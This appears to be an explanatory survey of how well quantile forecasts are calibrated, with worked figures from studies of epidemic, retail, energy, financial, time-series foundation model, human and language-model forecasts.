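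Even a calibrated forecast can have unequal penalties for overprediction and underprediction, so Bosse and colleagues warn against treating a large underprediction penalty as proof that forecasts are too low. For the exponential outcomes from earlier, exactly correct 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles give an average penalty of 0.005 for overprediction and 0.100 for underprediction, about 19 times as much. Outcomes exceed the upper quantile as often as they fall below the lower one, but by much greater distances.

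Cramer and colleagues found that the death forecasts generally received larger penalties for underprediction than for overprediction, and that the underprediction penalty grew most at long horizons. They conclude that the models underestimated how far deaths might rise. They may be right, but weekly deaths are skewed in the same direction as the exponential example, so correct forecasts could also have received larger penalties for underprediction.

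### Shop sales and electricity

Teams in the M5 Uncertainty competition predicted quantiles of Walmart's unit sales over 28 days, at nine levels from 0.005 to 0.995. The 42,840 series ranged from single products in single shops to company-wide totals. The competition ranked teams by pinball loss, so the ranking shows whose quantiles were most useful, but not whether sales fell below each quantile as often as its level implied.

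A calibration curve would also be hard to read for much of this data, because products that often sell nothing produce ties, as the bakery's wedding cakes did. The highest level is hard to check because sales should exceed a correct 0.995-quantile on average on only 0.14 of the 28 days in each series, so a check has to pool many products. Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, compare the forecasts separately by quantile level and by degree of aggregation, which keeps single products apart from company totals.

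A British energy competition gives more direct evidence about direction. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams forecast the combined output of the Hornsea 1 wind farm and the solar panels of eastern England. Every morning for three months, they submitted nine quantiles for each half-hour of the next day. The forecasts were live, so no team could fit its model to the outcomes.

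Most of the five best teams had calibrated quantiles. One of the five, UI BUD, was substantially biased but had the lowest daytime pinball loss of all teams. Like UI BUD, a group of other teams consistently predicted too much power, especially at night, when all of it came from wind. Their quantiles were too high, so the lower tail was overconfident and the upper tail underconfident.

Browell and colleagues suggest a possible cause. In January 2024, a month before the competition's scored period began, a cable fault limited how much power Hornsea 1 could export. The historical data contained no similar period, so a model trained on that data would predict too much power on windy days. The wind farm also shut down at times when electricity prices were negative. On 23 March it produced nothing for seven hours, which no team predicted. Negative prices affected 37 hours in all, or 1.7% of the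 competition. If output fell below the predicted 0.1-quantile in all of them, that alone would raise the observed frequency from the correct 10% to about 11.5%.

Electricity prices raise a different difficulty, because market rules can cap them. Pratap (2026), in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested forecasts for an Indian renewable-power market on 24,672 quarter-hours between January and September 2026:

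| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (rupees per MWh) | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prod v1 (decision trees) | 81.2% | 1,395 | 171.6 |
| Prod v2 (decision trees, more inputs) | 83.2% | 3,566 | 192.0 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 78.3% | 1,596 | 234.2 |

All three coverages are close to 80%, but the intervals of Prod v2 are more than twice as wide as those of the other two models. Also, 80% is not necessarily the right target, because about a quarter of prices were at or within 10 rupees of the cap of 10,000. When a correct forecast gives a 30% chance of reaching the cap, its 0.9-quantile is the cap. No price can exceed the cap, so the 80% interval should then cover 90% of outcomes. Coverage of 81.2% over the whole period could therefore mean that the intervals were too narrow away from the cap.

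Prod v1's intervals covered only 64% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees. Pratap presents this figure only as a diagnostic. As with the British price spikes, these cases were selected by their outcome, so the low coverage doesn't show that the model's lower quantiles were wrong.

### Finance: what regulators do with the count

Kupiec's test assesses a bank's value-at-risk violations statistically, but regulators use a simpler rule. In the system Campbell's review describes, a bank's required capital depends on a multiple of its average 1% value-at-risk over the previous 60 trading days. The multiple is 3 if there were at most four violations in the past 250 days. It rises with each further violation and reaches 4 at ten violations.

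If a bank's 1% quantile is exactly right and violations are independent, the bank has about an 11% chance of five or more violations in a year, which would raise its capital charge, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more. A bank that reports its 3% value-at-risk as its 1% value-at-risk has an 87% chance of at least five violations and a 22% chance of at least ten. The rule therefore catches most serious understatements of risk but also produces some false alarms.

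The multiple rises only when a bank has too many violations. A bank whose lower quantile is far too low may go years without a violation and get no warning, although it holds more capital than it needs. Since value-at-risk concerns losses, the count doesn't test the upper quantiles of returns.

### Finance: both tails of three US funds

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, checked both tails of the return forecasts for three US exchange-traded funds. SPY follows the S&P 500, TQQQ magnifies movements in large technology shares, and XLE holds energy companies. The forecasts came from a GARCH model, the standard way to predict tomorrow's volatility from the size of recent returns, with a Student's t distribution to allow for heavy tails. The target was for 10% of returns to fall beyond the predicted quantile on each side.

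For all three funds, returns fell below the lower quantile more than 10% of the time and rose above the upper quantile less than 10% of the time. Both quantiles were too high, so the model understated the risk of large losses and overstated the chance of large gains.

Unmodeled left skew is a plausible explanation, because Student's t distribution is symmetric, while a market crash is usually larger than any single day's gain. Cuonzo and Deliu produced a similar pattern in a simulation with strongly left-skewed outcomes and a target of 5% in each tail. Under the uncorrected benchmark, 6.3% of outcomes fell below the lower quantile and none rose above the upper one. Interval coverage was 93.7% instead of 90%, so the forecasts would have looked too cautious if only coverage had been checked. But both quantiles would also be too high if the model's return forecasts were too high overall, and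 distinguishing the two explanations would require checking the median or other quantile levels.

The three funds rise and fall with the same market, so their results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Cuonzo and Deliu also chose 2019 to 2021 for TQQQ and XLE to include the crash of early 2020, and a period chosen that way tends to contain many large losses. SPY is the better test because its record runs from 2018 to 2025 and includes calmer years.

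Aich and colleagues found that the same kind of model could do well in one market and badly in another during the 2020 crash. On 55 dates from February to April, its 95% intervals missed 3 returns on the S&P 500 and 16 on gold. Calibrated intervals would miss about 3 on average. These figures don't show whether the missed returns were above or below the intervals.

### Mostly width or mostly direction?

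The main fault in short-range weather ensembles and in the combined forecasts of COVID-19 deaths seems to be the width of the predicted ranges. Bias in one direction matters more in the combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases, which were too low, and in the forecasts for British wind power and the three US funds, where both tails were too high. Both tails were too low in the demand forecasts for the American power market PJM.

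Most of the individual epidemic models were overconfident, but GenCast's forecasts were mostly too wide for global weather and IFS-ENS's were too wide for cyclones, so these results don't support the general claim that forecasts are overconfident.

Width faults may also seem more common than they are, because the usual checks are designed to detect them. Interval coverage combines the misses on both sides, and the spread-skill ratio ignores the sign of an error. Researchers found several of the directional faults only when they checked each tail separately. They may be more likely to do that when they already suspect a directional fault, so these studies can't show how common such faults are either.

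The evidence better supports the narrower claim that forecasts tend to err in one direction when conditions move away from those in recent data. Epidemic forecasts were too low as waves grew and too high as they receded, and the wind forecasts may have been too high because their training data came from before the cable fault. The direction of the error depends on the direction of the change, so a user can't permanently correct it by widening the intervals or adding a constant.

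## How well calibrated are the quantiles of neural networks and time-series foundation models?

Deep-learning researchers took up quantile calibration later than weather forecasters and economists. They first studied calibration in classifiers, which give probabilities for categories such as "cat" or "dog". Dheur and Ben Taieb trace much of the interest in calibration to a 2017 finding that common image and text classifiers were miscalibrated. A year later, Kuleshov and colleagues adapted a method for correcting classifiers to models that predict quantities, and used the quantile calibration curve to check the result.

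They used eight small public datasets, with between 194 and 8,192 cases, and kept a quarter of each for testing. These are the calibration errors on three of them, as sums of squared gaps:

| Dataset | Neural network | Same network after correction | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto | 0.205 | 0.017 | 0.242 |
| stocks | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.229 |
| wine | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.096 |

If the sum runs over the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, an error of 0.205 means a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, and an error of 0.017 means a gap of about 4. Ensembles, already a popular way to improve uncertainty estimates, had a lower error than the single network on only five of the eight datasets and a higher error on two.

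The errors after correction may be mostly noise. The smallest test set had about 48 outcomes, and a perfect forecaster's expected error on a set that size is 0.034 over those nine levels. Errors around 0.2 are much less likely to be due to chance, but squared gaps don't show whether the quantiles were too high or too low.

### A lower loss with worse calibration

The network in the table predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Training a network directly on quantiles with the pinball loss avoids assuming that shape, but lowering the loss can worsen calibration. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that if a model's quantiles have exactly the right observed frequencies on a finite dataset, some other model has a lower pinball loss at every level on that dataset and worse calibration. In an extreme case, a model that predicts the actual outcome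 as every quantile has zero loss, although 100% of outcomes are at or below its 0.1-quantile.

A flexible network can move some way towards this extreme during training. In a simulated example, the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. The loss could still fall because the predictions became more informative faster than they became miscalibrated. When one would normally stop training, the predicted distributions were narrower than the true noise.

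The average absolute gap for the network trained with the pinball loss ranged from 0.026 to 0.098 across eight public datasets. Another method estimates quantiles from groups of similar cases and then trains a network to reproduce those estimates. This method's gaps were smaller on all eight, ranging from 0.016 to 0.068.

Chung and colleagues also predicted ten properties of the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor from 468 inputs. The pinball-trained network was the sharpest method on all ten, and its average gaps ranged from 0.031 to 0.058. A network that assumed normally distributed outcomes had much larger gaps, from 0.084 to 0.169, although its intervals were the widest on nine of the ten.

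### Fifty-seven datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb ran a much larger comparison, on 57 datasets. They trained networks that predict a mixture of three normal distributions and networks that predict 64 quantiles. The quantile networks were less well calibrated than the mixtures trained by maximum likelihood, which fits the concern about the pinball loss. But predicting more quantiles improved calibration, so the number of quantiles matters as well as the loss.

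Their smallest test sets had only about 20 outcomes, for which even a perfect forecaster would have a PCE of about 0.07. They therefore simulated a perfect forecaster's PCE 10,000 times for each dataset and compared the mixture model's PCE with the simulated values. For most datasets, the model's PCE was higher than all of them. Yet after correcting for multiple tests, they report rejecting calibration on only 11 of the 57 datasets. These results are hard to reconcile, because calibration should still be rejected after the correction they used if the PCE is above every simulated value. Perhaps 11 is the number of datasets on which they did not reject calibration. Either way, miscalibration was too common to be chance, but it could have affected about a fifth of the datasets or about four fifths.

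### How foundation models express uncertainty

All of these networks learned from the same dataset they were later tested on. A *time-series foundation model* (TSFM) instead learns from a large collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and sales, and forecasts a new series from its recent values. The grocer could give such a model two years of strawberry sales and get quantiles without training anything.

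*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a study from November 2026, sorts these models by what they output:

| Output | How to get the 0.9-quantile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | Calculate it from the distribution, or draw samples | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.1 |
| Probabilities of many narrow ranges (bins) | Add up the probabilities from the lowest bin until they reach 0.9 | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
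| Quantiles | Read it off | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM |
| Simulated futures | Sort the simulated values and take the one that 90% of them do not exceed | Sundial, TimeDiT |

Models that output quantiles usually learn them with the pinball loss. They don't assume a distribution shape, but most of them provide only the levels chosen before training. Models that output a distribution or a set of bins can give a quantile at any level, though its accuracy in the tails depends on the distribution's shape or the width of the bins. Quantiles computed from simulated futures also contain sampling noise. This noise seems to matter little in practice, since raising the number of samples from 100 to 500 changed the average calibration errors by at most 0.002.

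### Five models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues tested five TSFMs that output quantiles: Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these models with the classical method ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, which they fitted to each dataset separately. Each forecast covered the next 64 time steps. The table gives PCE over levels 0.1 to 0.9, and its last column gives CCE, which is positive when the intervals contain too few of the observed values.

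| Dataset | PCE, five TSFMs | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | CCE, five TSFMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews per hour | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | −0.024 to 0.007 |
| Walmart sales per day | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | −0.026 to 0.051 |
| Blood glucose every 5 minutes | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | −0.050 to 0.034 |
| Heart rate every second | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | −0.061 to 0.105 |
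| New York crimes per day | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | −0.041 to 0.015 |
| US patents per month | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.028 to 0.201 |

Except on patents, the TSFMs' quantiles were typically within about five percentage points of their nominal levels. Their intervals covered too much about as often as too little. YingLong tended most towards overconfidence, particularly on heart rates and patents.

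Two of the five models, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, were trained on the Walmart data, but this evidently didn't help them much, because they had the highest PCE on that dataset.

The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing than it looks in the table. The study included a control series of pure, normally distributed noise, on which ARIMA should be close to perfect. Instead, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, and its CCE was −0.244, almost exactly what doubling the standard deviation produces. Such a large error on such an easy series suggests a problem in how the study set up ARIMA or calculated its intervals. This casts doubt on the claim that the TSFMs beat classical methods, but doesn't affect the TSFMs' own low PCE.

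The glucose data give another example of a good score with poor calibration. ARIMA had the lowest weighted pinball loss of the seven methods, slightly below TiRex's, but its PCE was more than four times TiRex's.

Adler and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the overconfidence often seen in large image and text models because the pinball loss rewards good quantiles directly. But networks trained with the same loss became too sharp in the experiments of *Beyond Pinball Loss*, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training data may matter more. A network can fit chance patterns in a few hundred cases much more easily than in a huge and varied collection of series.

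### Why normal distributions came out too wide

Adler and colleagues tested whether the form of the output affects calibration by keeping the main body of each TSFM and training new final layers, or *heads*. One head predicted quantiles, one a normal distribution, one a Student's t distribution and one a mixture of distributions. The normal heads were consistently underconfident and usually had the highest calibration error. The other three were about equally good.

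The study's tentative explanation is that a normal distribution isn't flexible enough. Heavy tails would explain the direction of the error. If a series is usually quiet but sometimes jumps, a normal distribution wide enough to make the jumps plausible is too wide for ordinary days. The normal forecasts of t-distributed errors discussed earlier showed this pattern, but were too narrow in the extreme tails. The normal heads could also be too narrow there, and CCE wouldn't detect this because its widest interval runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile.

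### Forecasts that feed on their own output

Many TSFMs can predict only a limited number of steps at once, such as 64. To forecast 256 steps, they predict a block, add it to the history as if it had already happened, and predict the next block. Researchers call this *autoregressive* forecasting. Adler and colleagues found that it made all the TSFMs they tested this way overconfident, even though the same models showed no consistent tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence over 64 steps.

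The simplest version adds only the predicted median to the history. Suppose demand follows a random walk, changing each day by a random amount with standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the total change after t days is √t, or 16 after 256 days. A model that works in blocks of 64 days starts its fourth block from the median for day 192, as if that value were certain, so its standard deviation for day 256 is only √64 = 8. If the changes are normal, the model's 80% interval for that day covers 48% of outcomes. With blocks of 16 days, the standard deviation is 4 and coverage falls to 25%.

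Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM use this simple version by default. Two other methods carry some of the uncertainty forward:

- *Branching*, which Moirai 2.0 uses, makes nine copies of the history and extends each with a different predicted quantile. The model forecasts the next block from every copy, which gives 81 values per step, and then reduces them to nine quantiles again.
- The *trajectory* method, from a model called Toto, samples a random value at each step to make one possible future, continues from there, and repeats this many times (100 in the study). The quantiles come from the collection of futures.

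Both methods still lose uncertainty. With branching, one likely reason is that the nine copies stop at the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles and so omit the tails. For a normal distribution, nine such quantiles, equally weighted, have only 60% of the variance, and this loss recurs with every block.

The trajectory method has a subtler problem because the model predicts a distribution for each step in a block but not how the steps move together. A sampled future therefore jumps from step to step, whereas real demand that is unusually high on Monday tends to be high on Tuesday too. When the model uses such a future as history, the highs and lows partly cancel, and its next forecast is likely to stay too close to the middle.

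In the 256-step tests, the trajectory method was generally better calibrated than branching. Shorter blocks made both more overconfident, as one would expect if each new block loses some uncertainty. CCE was often above 0.15 when branching used blocks of 16 or 32 steps. TiRex and YingLong can forecast all 256 steps without using their own predictions as history, and neither was clearly overconfident or underconfident at that length.

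### Judging each horizon separately

The figures from Adler and colleagues combine all 64 steps, so errors at different horizons can cancel. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures how much error disappears in this way. It tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from a public benchmark called GIFT-Eval, where a configuration is a dataset at a particular time resolution, such as hourly or daily. For each model, it calculated three averages:

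- the *pooled* PCE, which combines all horizons before taking the gaps,
- the *horizon-wise* PCE, which takes the gaps at each horizon and then averages them,
- the *conditional* error, which also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile.

| Model | Pooled PCE | Horizon-wise PCE | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
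| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The *horizon gap* is the horizon-wise PCE minus the pooled PCE. Suppose 95% of outcomes are at or below the grocer's 0.9-quantiles for tomorrow, and 85% are at or below those for next week. The pooled frequency is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. But each horizon is off by 0.05, so the horizon gap is 0.05.

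The *conditioning gap* is the conditional error minus the horizon-wise PCE. Suppose that in forecasts for the next day, 98% of outcomes are at or below the predicted 0.9-quantile when that quantile is low, and 82% are when it is high. If the two cases are equally common, the overall frequency is 90%, so the horizon-wise error is 0. The error within each group is 0.08, so the conditioning gap is also 0.08.

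Across all models and datasets, the horizon-wise PCE was on average 40% higher than the pooled PCE. Some of that increase is noise, because each horizon has fewer outcomes than the pool and chance raises PCE more in small samples. But the significance tests mentioned earlier show that most of the horizon gaps weren't due to chance alone.

The study estimates how much of the conditioning gap is noise by shuffling. It randomly reassigns each series' record of which outcomes fell below which quantiles to another series, which breaks any link between the records and the predicted values, and then recalculates the gap. The gap that remains after subtracting the average shuffled gap reflects real errors, and it is 0.018 for Chronos-Bolt-Base (down from 0.040) and 0.006 for TimesFM-2.5 (down from 0.024).

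Calibration was worse at longer forecast horizons. On the 21 configurations with tasks of different lengths, the average horizon-wise PCE was 0.073 for short tasks (49 steps on average) and 0.144 for long ones (737 steps).

Sundial's miscalibration hardly depends on the horizon or the predicted value. Its pooled error is large, consistent with the 40% coverage of its 80% intervals, so a user would see the problem in an ordinary calibration curve.

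### Pollution peaks and traffic jams

Some of the worst errors came from models with good pooled curves. Moirai-Small, which did badly at pollution peaks, had a pooled PCE of only 0.015 on the same hourly data. When its 0.1-quantile was in the highest fifth of its range, 27% of outcomes fell below it, compared with only about 2% when it was in the lowest fifth. A city that used the 0.1-quantile as a cautious minimum on the days with the highest forecasts would find pollution below it nearly three times as often as the stated 10%.

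Chronos-T5-Small made the corresponding error with traffic speeds in Seattle, measured every five minutes. When it predicted congestion, traffic was often faster than forecast, with 29% of actual speeds above its 0.9-quantile, compared with 4% when it predicted fast traffic.

These groups are fair because anyone could have formed them from the forecasts alone. The study found the same tendency towards extreme forecasts in five other model-dataset pairs, but it chose those pairs for their small pooled errors and significant conditioning gaps. Its method also assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the predicted quantile rises. Extreme forecasts produce this pattern, but the method could easily miss forecasts that are not extreme enough.

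Errors can also cancel over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tracks how often the intervals of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 covered daily bike rentals in each run of 100 consecutive forecasts. It argues that intervals can have the intended coverage on average but be unreliable when rentals become more or less variable. Some variation in coverage is inevitable, because even perfect 90% intervals would typically cover between about 84% and 96% of outcomes over 100 independent forecasts.

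### Do the two large studies disagree?

Adler and colleagues conclude that TSFMs tend to be well calibrated, while the November 2026 study finds widespread miscalibration, but their measurements don't really conflict. Both tested the same versions of Chronos-Bolt and TiRex. Averaged over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues, the two models had a PCE of 0.058 and 0.056. In the November 2026 study, their pooled PCE over the 55 configurations was 0.051 and 0.050. The calculations differ slightly, since Adler and colleagues compute PCE for each series before averaging.

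The studies seem to disagree partly because they assess calibration differently. Adler and colleagues treat a PCE of about 0.05 as good, compare it with much worse baselines, and test whether the errors share a direction. The later study breaks the average down to find errors at particular horizons and predicted values. It also includes Sundial and Chronos-T5, whose large errors make calibration look worse overall, and datasets with so many zeros that even a perfect forecast would have a high PCE.

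The evidence supports using the quantiles of the better TSFMs with modest caution for someone who uses all of a model's forecasts together, such as a wholesaler who supplies hundreds of shops. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another TSFM, reports a similar result from its developers' own tests. Over 97 forecasting tasks, the observed frequencies were within 0.014 of the nominal level at all eleven quantile levels, and the coverage of the two intervals they checked was 0.016 and 0.022 below nominal. However, these figures pool all 97 tasks, so errors in different tasks could have cancelled out.

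The evidence is much weaker for someone who needs the quantile for 8 a.m. tomorrow or for the next pollution peak. They should check those forecasts separately, even if the model has a good published PCE. The November 2026 study didn't test any classical methods, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Classical forecasts may have hidden errors of the same size.

An average over datasets is also a poor estimate of the calibration error on any particular one. For Chronos-Bolt-Base, the standard deviation of the pooled PCE across the 55 configurations was about 0.047, almost as large as the average.

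### Beyond the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles

The main results of both studies use only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so they don't show whether a hospital can rely on a 0.99-quantile of admissions. The separate tail check by Adler and colleagues also used no levels outside this range, and they recommend that future work test levels as extreme as 0.001 and 0.999.

The November 2026 study went further out for four models, on 42 configurations. These are the average absolute gaps:

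| Model | Level 0.01 | Level 0.1 | Level 0.9 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Sundial | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.193 | 0.128 |

An observed frequency at level 0.01 can be at most 0.01 too low, so Sundial's gap of 0.154 must come almost entirely from frequencies that were too high. Roughly 15% of outcomes fell below its 0.01-quantile and 13% above its 0.99-quantile, instead of 1% each. Chronos-T5-Small was also badly overconfident in both tails.

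The study notes that the gaps of Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 shrink towards the tails. However, they grow relative to the nominal level. On average, the gap is about half the nominal level at 0.1 but as large as it at 0.01, as it would be if either 2% of outcomes or none fell below the quantile. Much of this could be noise, because the standard error at level 0.01 is also 0.010 with 100 outcomes. Pooling more series and horizons reduces the noise, but it also gives errors in opposite directions more chance to cancel.

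## Do the quantiles stated by language models and people hold?

Without forecasting software, the grocer might ask an experienced shop assistant or a chatbot for tomorrow's 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles. People often rely on such stated quantiles when they have too little data to fit a model. The same calibration check works here, because it needs only the quantiles and the outcomes.

### Students and weather forecasters

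Alpert and Raiffa (2013) describe the best-known experiments in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which first circulated as a draft in 1969. They asked Harvard students for quantiles of quantities whose true values the students didn't know. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a classroom version, states that the median salary of a Boston Red Sox baseball player was $1,000,000 in 1998 and asks for the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles of the 2008 median.

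Each student gave a median, the two quartiles (the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles) and two extreme values. A true value outside the extremes counted as a *surprise*. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of such experiments, reports the results. Asking for more extreme values made almost no difference to the share of surprises. Students who gave 0.01- and 0.99-quantiles had 46% surprises, while calibrated quantiles would give 2%. Others gave 0.001- and 0.999-quantiles and had 40% instead of 0.2%. When students gave the minimum and maximum possible values, 47% of the true values fell outside them.

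Three more groups answered ten questions, received a detailed report on their errors with advice to spread out their extreme quantiles, and then answered ten new questions:

| Students | Between the quartiles, before | After | Surprises, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups from the business school | 33% | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| One group from a course for other departments | 36% | 43% | 21% | 9% |
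| Correct quantiles | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% |

Training helped, but the extreme quantiles remained much worse than the quartiles. The business students' quartiles contained 33% of the true values. If their errors had been normal and correctly centred, this would mean that their distributions had 63% of the correct standard deviation, and 14% of the true values would have been surprises. In fact, 39% were. Either the students placed their extreme quantiles especially badly, or a few questions produced very large errors.

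The exact percentages depend heavily on the questions. Hundreds of answers to the same ten questions are not independent, since one misleading question can surprise nearly everyone. Two of the original questions were about the students themselves, such as the share who preferred bourbon to Scotch, and only 17% of the answers to those were surprises. A 1975 study by Selvidge used only questions of this kind and found 10% surprises for the 0.01- and 0.99-quantiles, still five times the correct 2%, but 24% for the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, close to the correct 20%.

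More information did not always help. In a 1973 study by Brown, each question came with extensive historical data, such as eight years of consumer prices, but 42% of the true values still fell outside the extreme quantiles people gave. On 11 of the 14 questions, the true value lay between the historical minimum and maximum, so using those as the extreme quantiles would have captured it.

The surprise rate also depends on how the question is asked. In another experiment in the review, people who gave quantiles directly had 34% surprises. Others judged the probability that the quantity exceeded each of five given values, and the distributions built from their answers had 5% surprises. Part of this improvement may come from the given values, which gave people an idea of the plausible range.

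Weather forecasters did much better in two studies by Murphy and Winkler. They gave 0.125- and 0.875-quantiles for the next day's high temperature, so 25% of temperatures should have fallen outside the two quantiles. In one study 27% did, and in the other 21%. Unlike the students, the forecasters were predicting a familiar quantity and had years of practice with probabilities.

But a 1971 study by Staël von Holstein found poor calibration among weather forecasters too, and it reported the lower and upper tails separately. The 28 participants gave 1,269 distributions for temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. A quarter of the outcomes fell below the 0.07-quantile and a quarter above the 0.79-quantile. The distributions were overconfident in both tails, but outcomes fell in the lower tail more than three times as often as stated and in the upper tail only 1.2 times as often. If the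 errors were normal, the distributions had about 59% of the correct standard deviation and were centered about 0.2 standard deviations too high.

Lichtenstein and colleagues worried about the effect of such errors on a safety analysis. A large US study of nuclear power had described failure rates by their 5% and 95% limits at each stage of its calculation. If experts set these limits too close together at several stages, the errors compound instead of cancelling.

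### Forecasts of AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence is a harder subject than tomorrow's temperature, because forecasters have only a short record to learn from. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe in *AI 2025 Forecasts* a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. About half of the questions asked for the best AI score on a test, or *benchmark*, by the end of 2025. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the share of these intervals that contained the outcome:

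| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
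| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The average coverage of 77% is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only seven outcomes, however many people forecast each one, and a single surprising year for the industry could affect most of them. The 86% for OSWorld may also be based on an earlier resolution of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later revised.

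The survey results don't show how many outcomes were above the intervals and how many below. Judging by the medians, though, it's probable that most people who missed the revenue figure set their upper quantile too low and that most who missed on public concern set their lower quantile too high. Both errors lower the coverage, but they need opposite corrections.

In an earlier contest, forecasters clearly underestimated the scores on two of four benchmarks. In 2021, the platform Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy, collected predictions of the best scores by 30 June 2022. According to *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The results on the other two benchmarks were within the plausible range,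 one higher than forecast and one lower.

Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was about a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely have been above his 0.95-quantile anyway. The deciding MATH result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked better a day earlier. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that a year later, the MATH result was within Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it.

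A larger tournament shows how errors can cancel when questions are pooled. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. It calculated the PIT of each outcome, reversing the scale where necessary so that high values always meant faster progress than expected. The pooled values were compatible with a uniform distribution, but benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Comparing these groups is fair because anyone could have sorted the questions this way before they resolved.

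The lower tail was probably overconfident as well. When progress was slower than the median forecast, the outcome was more often below the 0.1-quantile than between that quantile and the median. With correct quantiles, it would be below the 0.1-quantile only a quarter as often as in between. If half of the 69 outcomes were below their medians, at least 18 were below their 0.1-quantiles, when about 7 should have been. The observed and expected proportions would then differ by 0.16, which is roughly the largest difference that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reject with 69 outcomes, so the test could easily fail to detect the overconfidence.

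Another tournament involved 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong track records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of its questions, which people answered in 2022 and which resolved by mid-2025. Language models scored higher than the forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This supports the view that upper quantiles for benchmark scores were too low in those years, but it is not independent confirmation because MATH and MMLU were also in the Hypermind contest. By 2025 the errors on benchmarks were smaller, and the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

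### Language models on questions from the news

In *QuantSightBench*, published in April, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 language models on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

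If all the intervals had been correct and the outcomes independent, coverage would almost certainly have been between 87% and 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. If the errors were normal and correctly centred, Gemini's intervals were 76% as wide as they should have been, and DeepSeek's were 53% as wide.

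Newer models in the study generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Developers have released stronger models since April, so these figures may understate how well current models do.

Coverage was lower for larger answers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Grouping questions by their outcomes in this way can make even good forecasts look bad. The effect is probably small here, because a question about a national budget in dollars has a large answer whatever happens. Grouping by the predicted median would avoid the problem.

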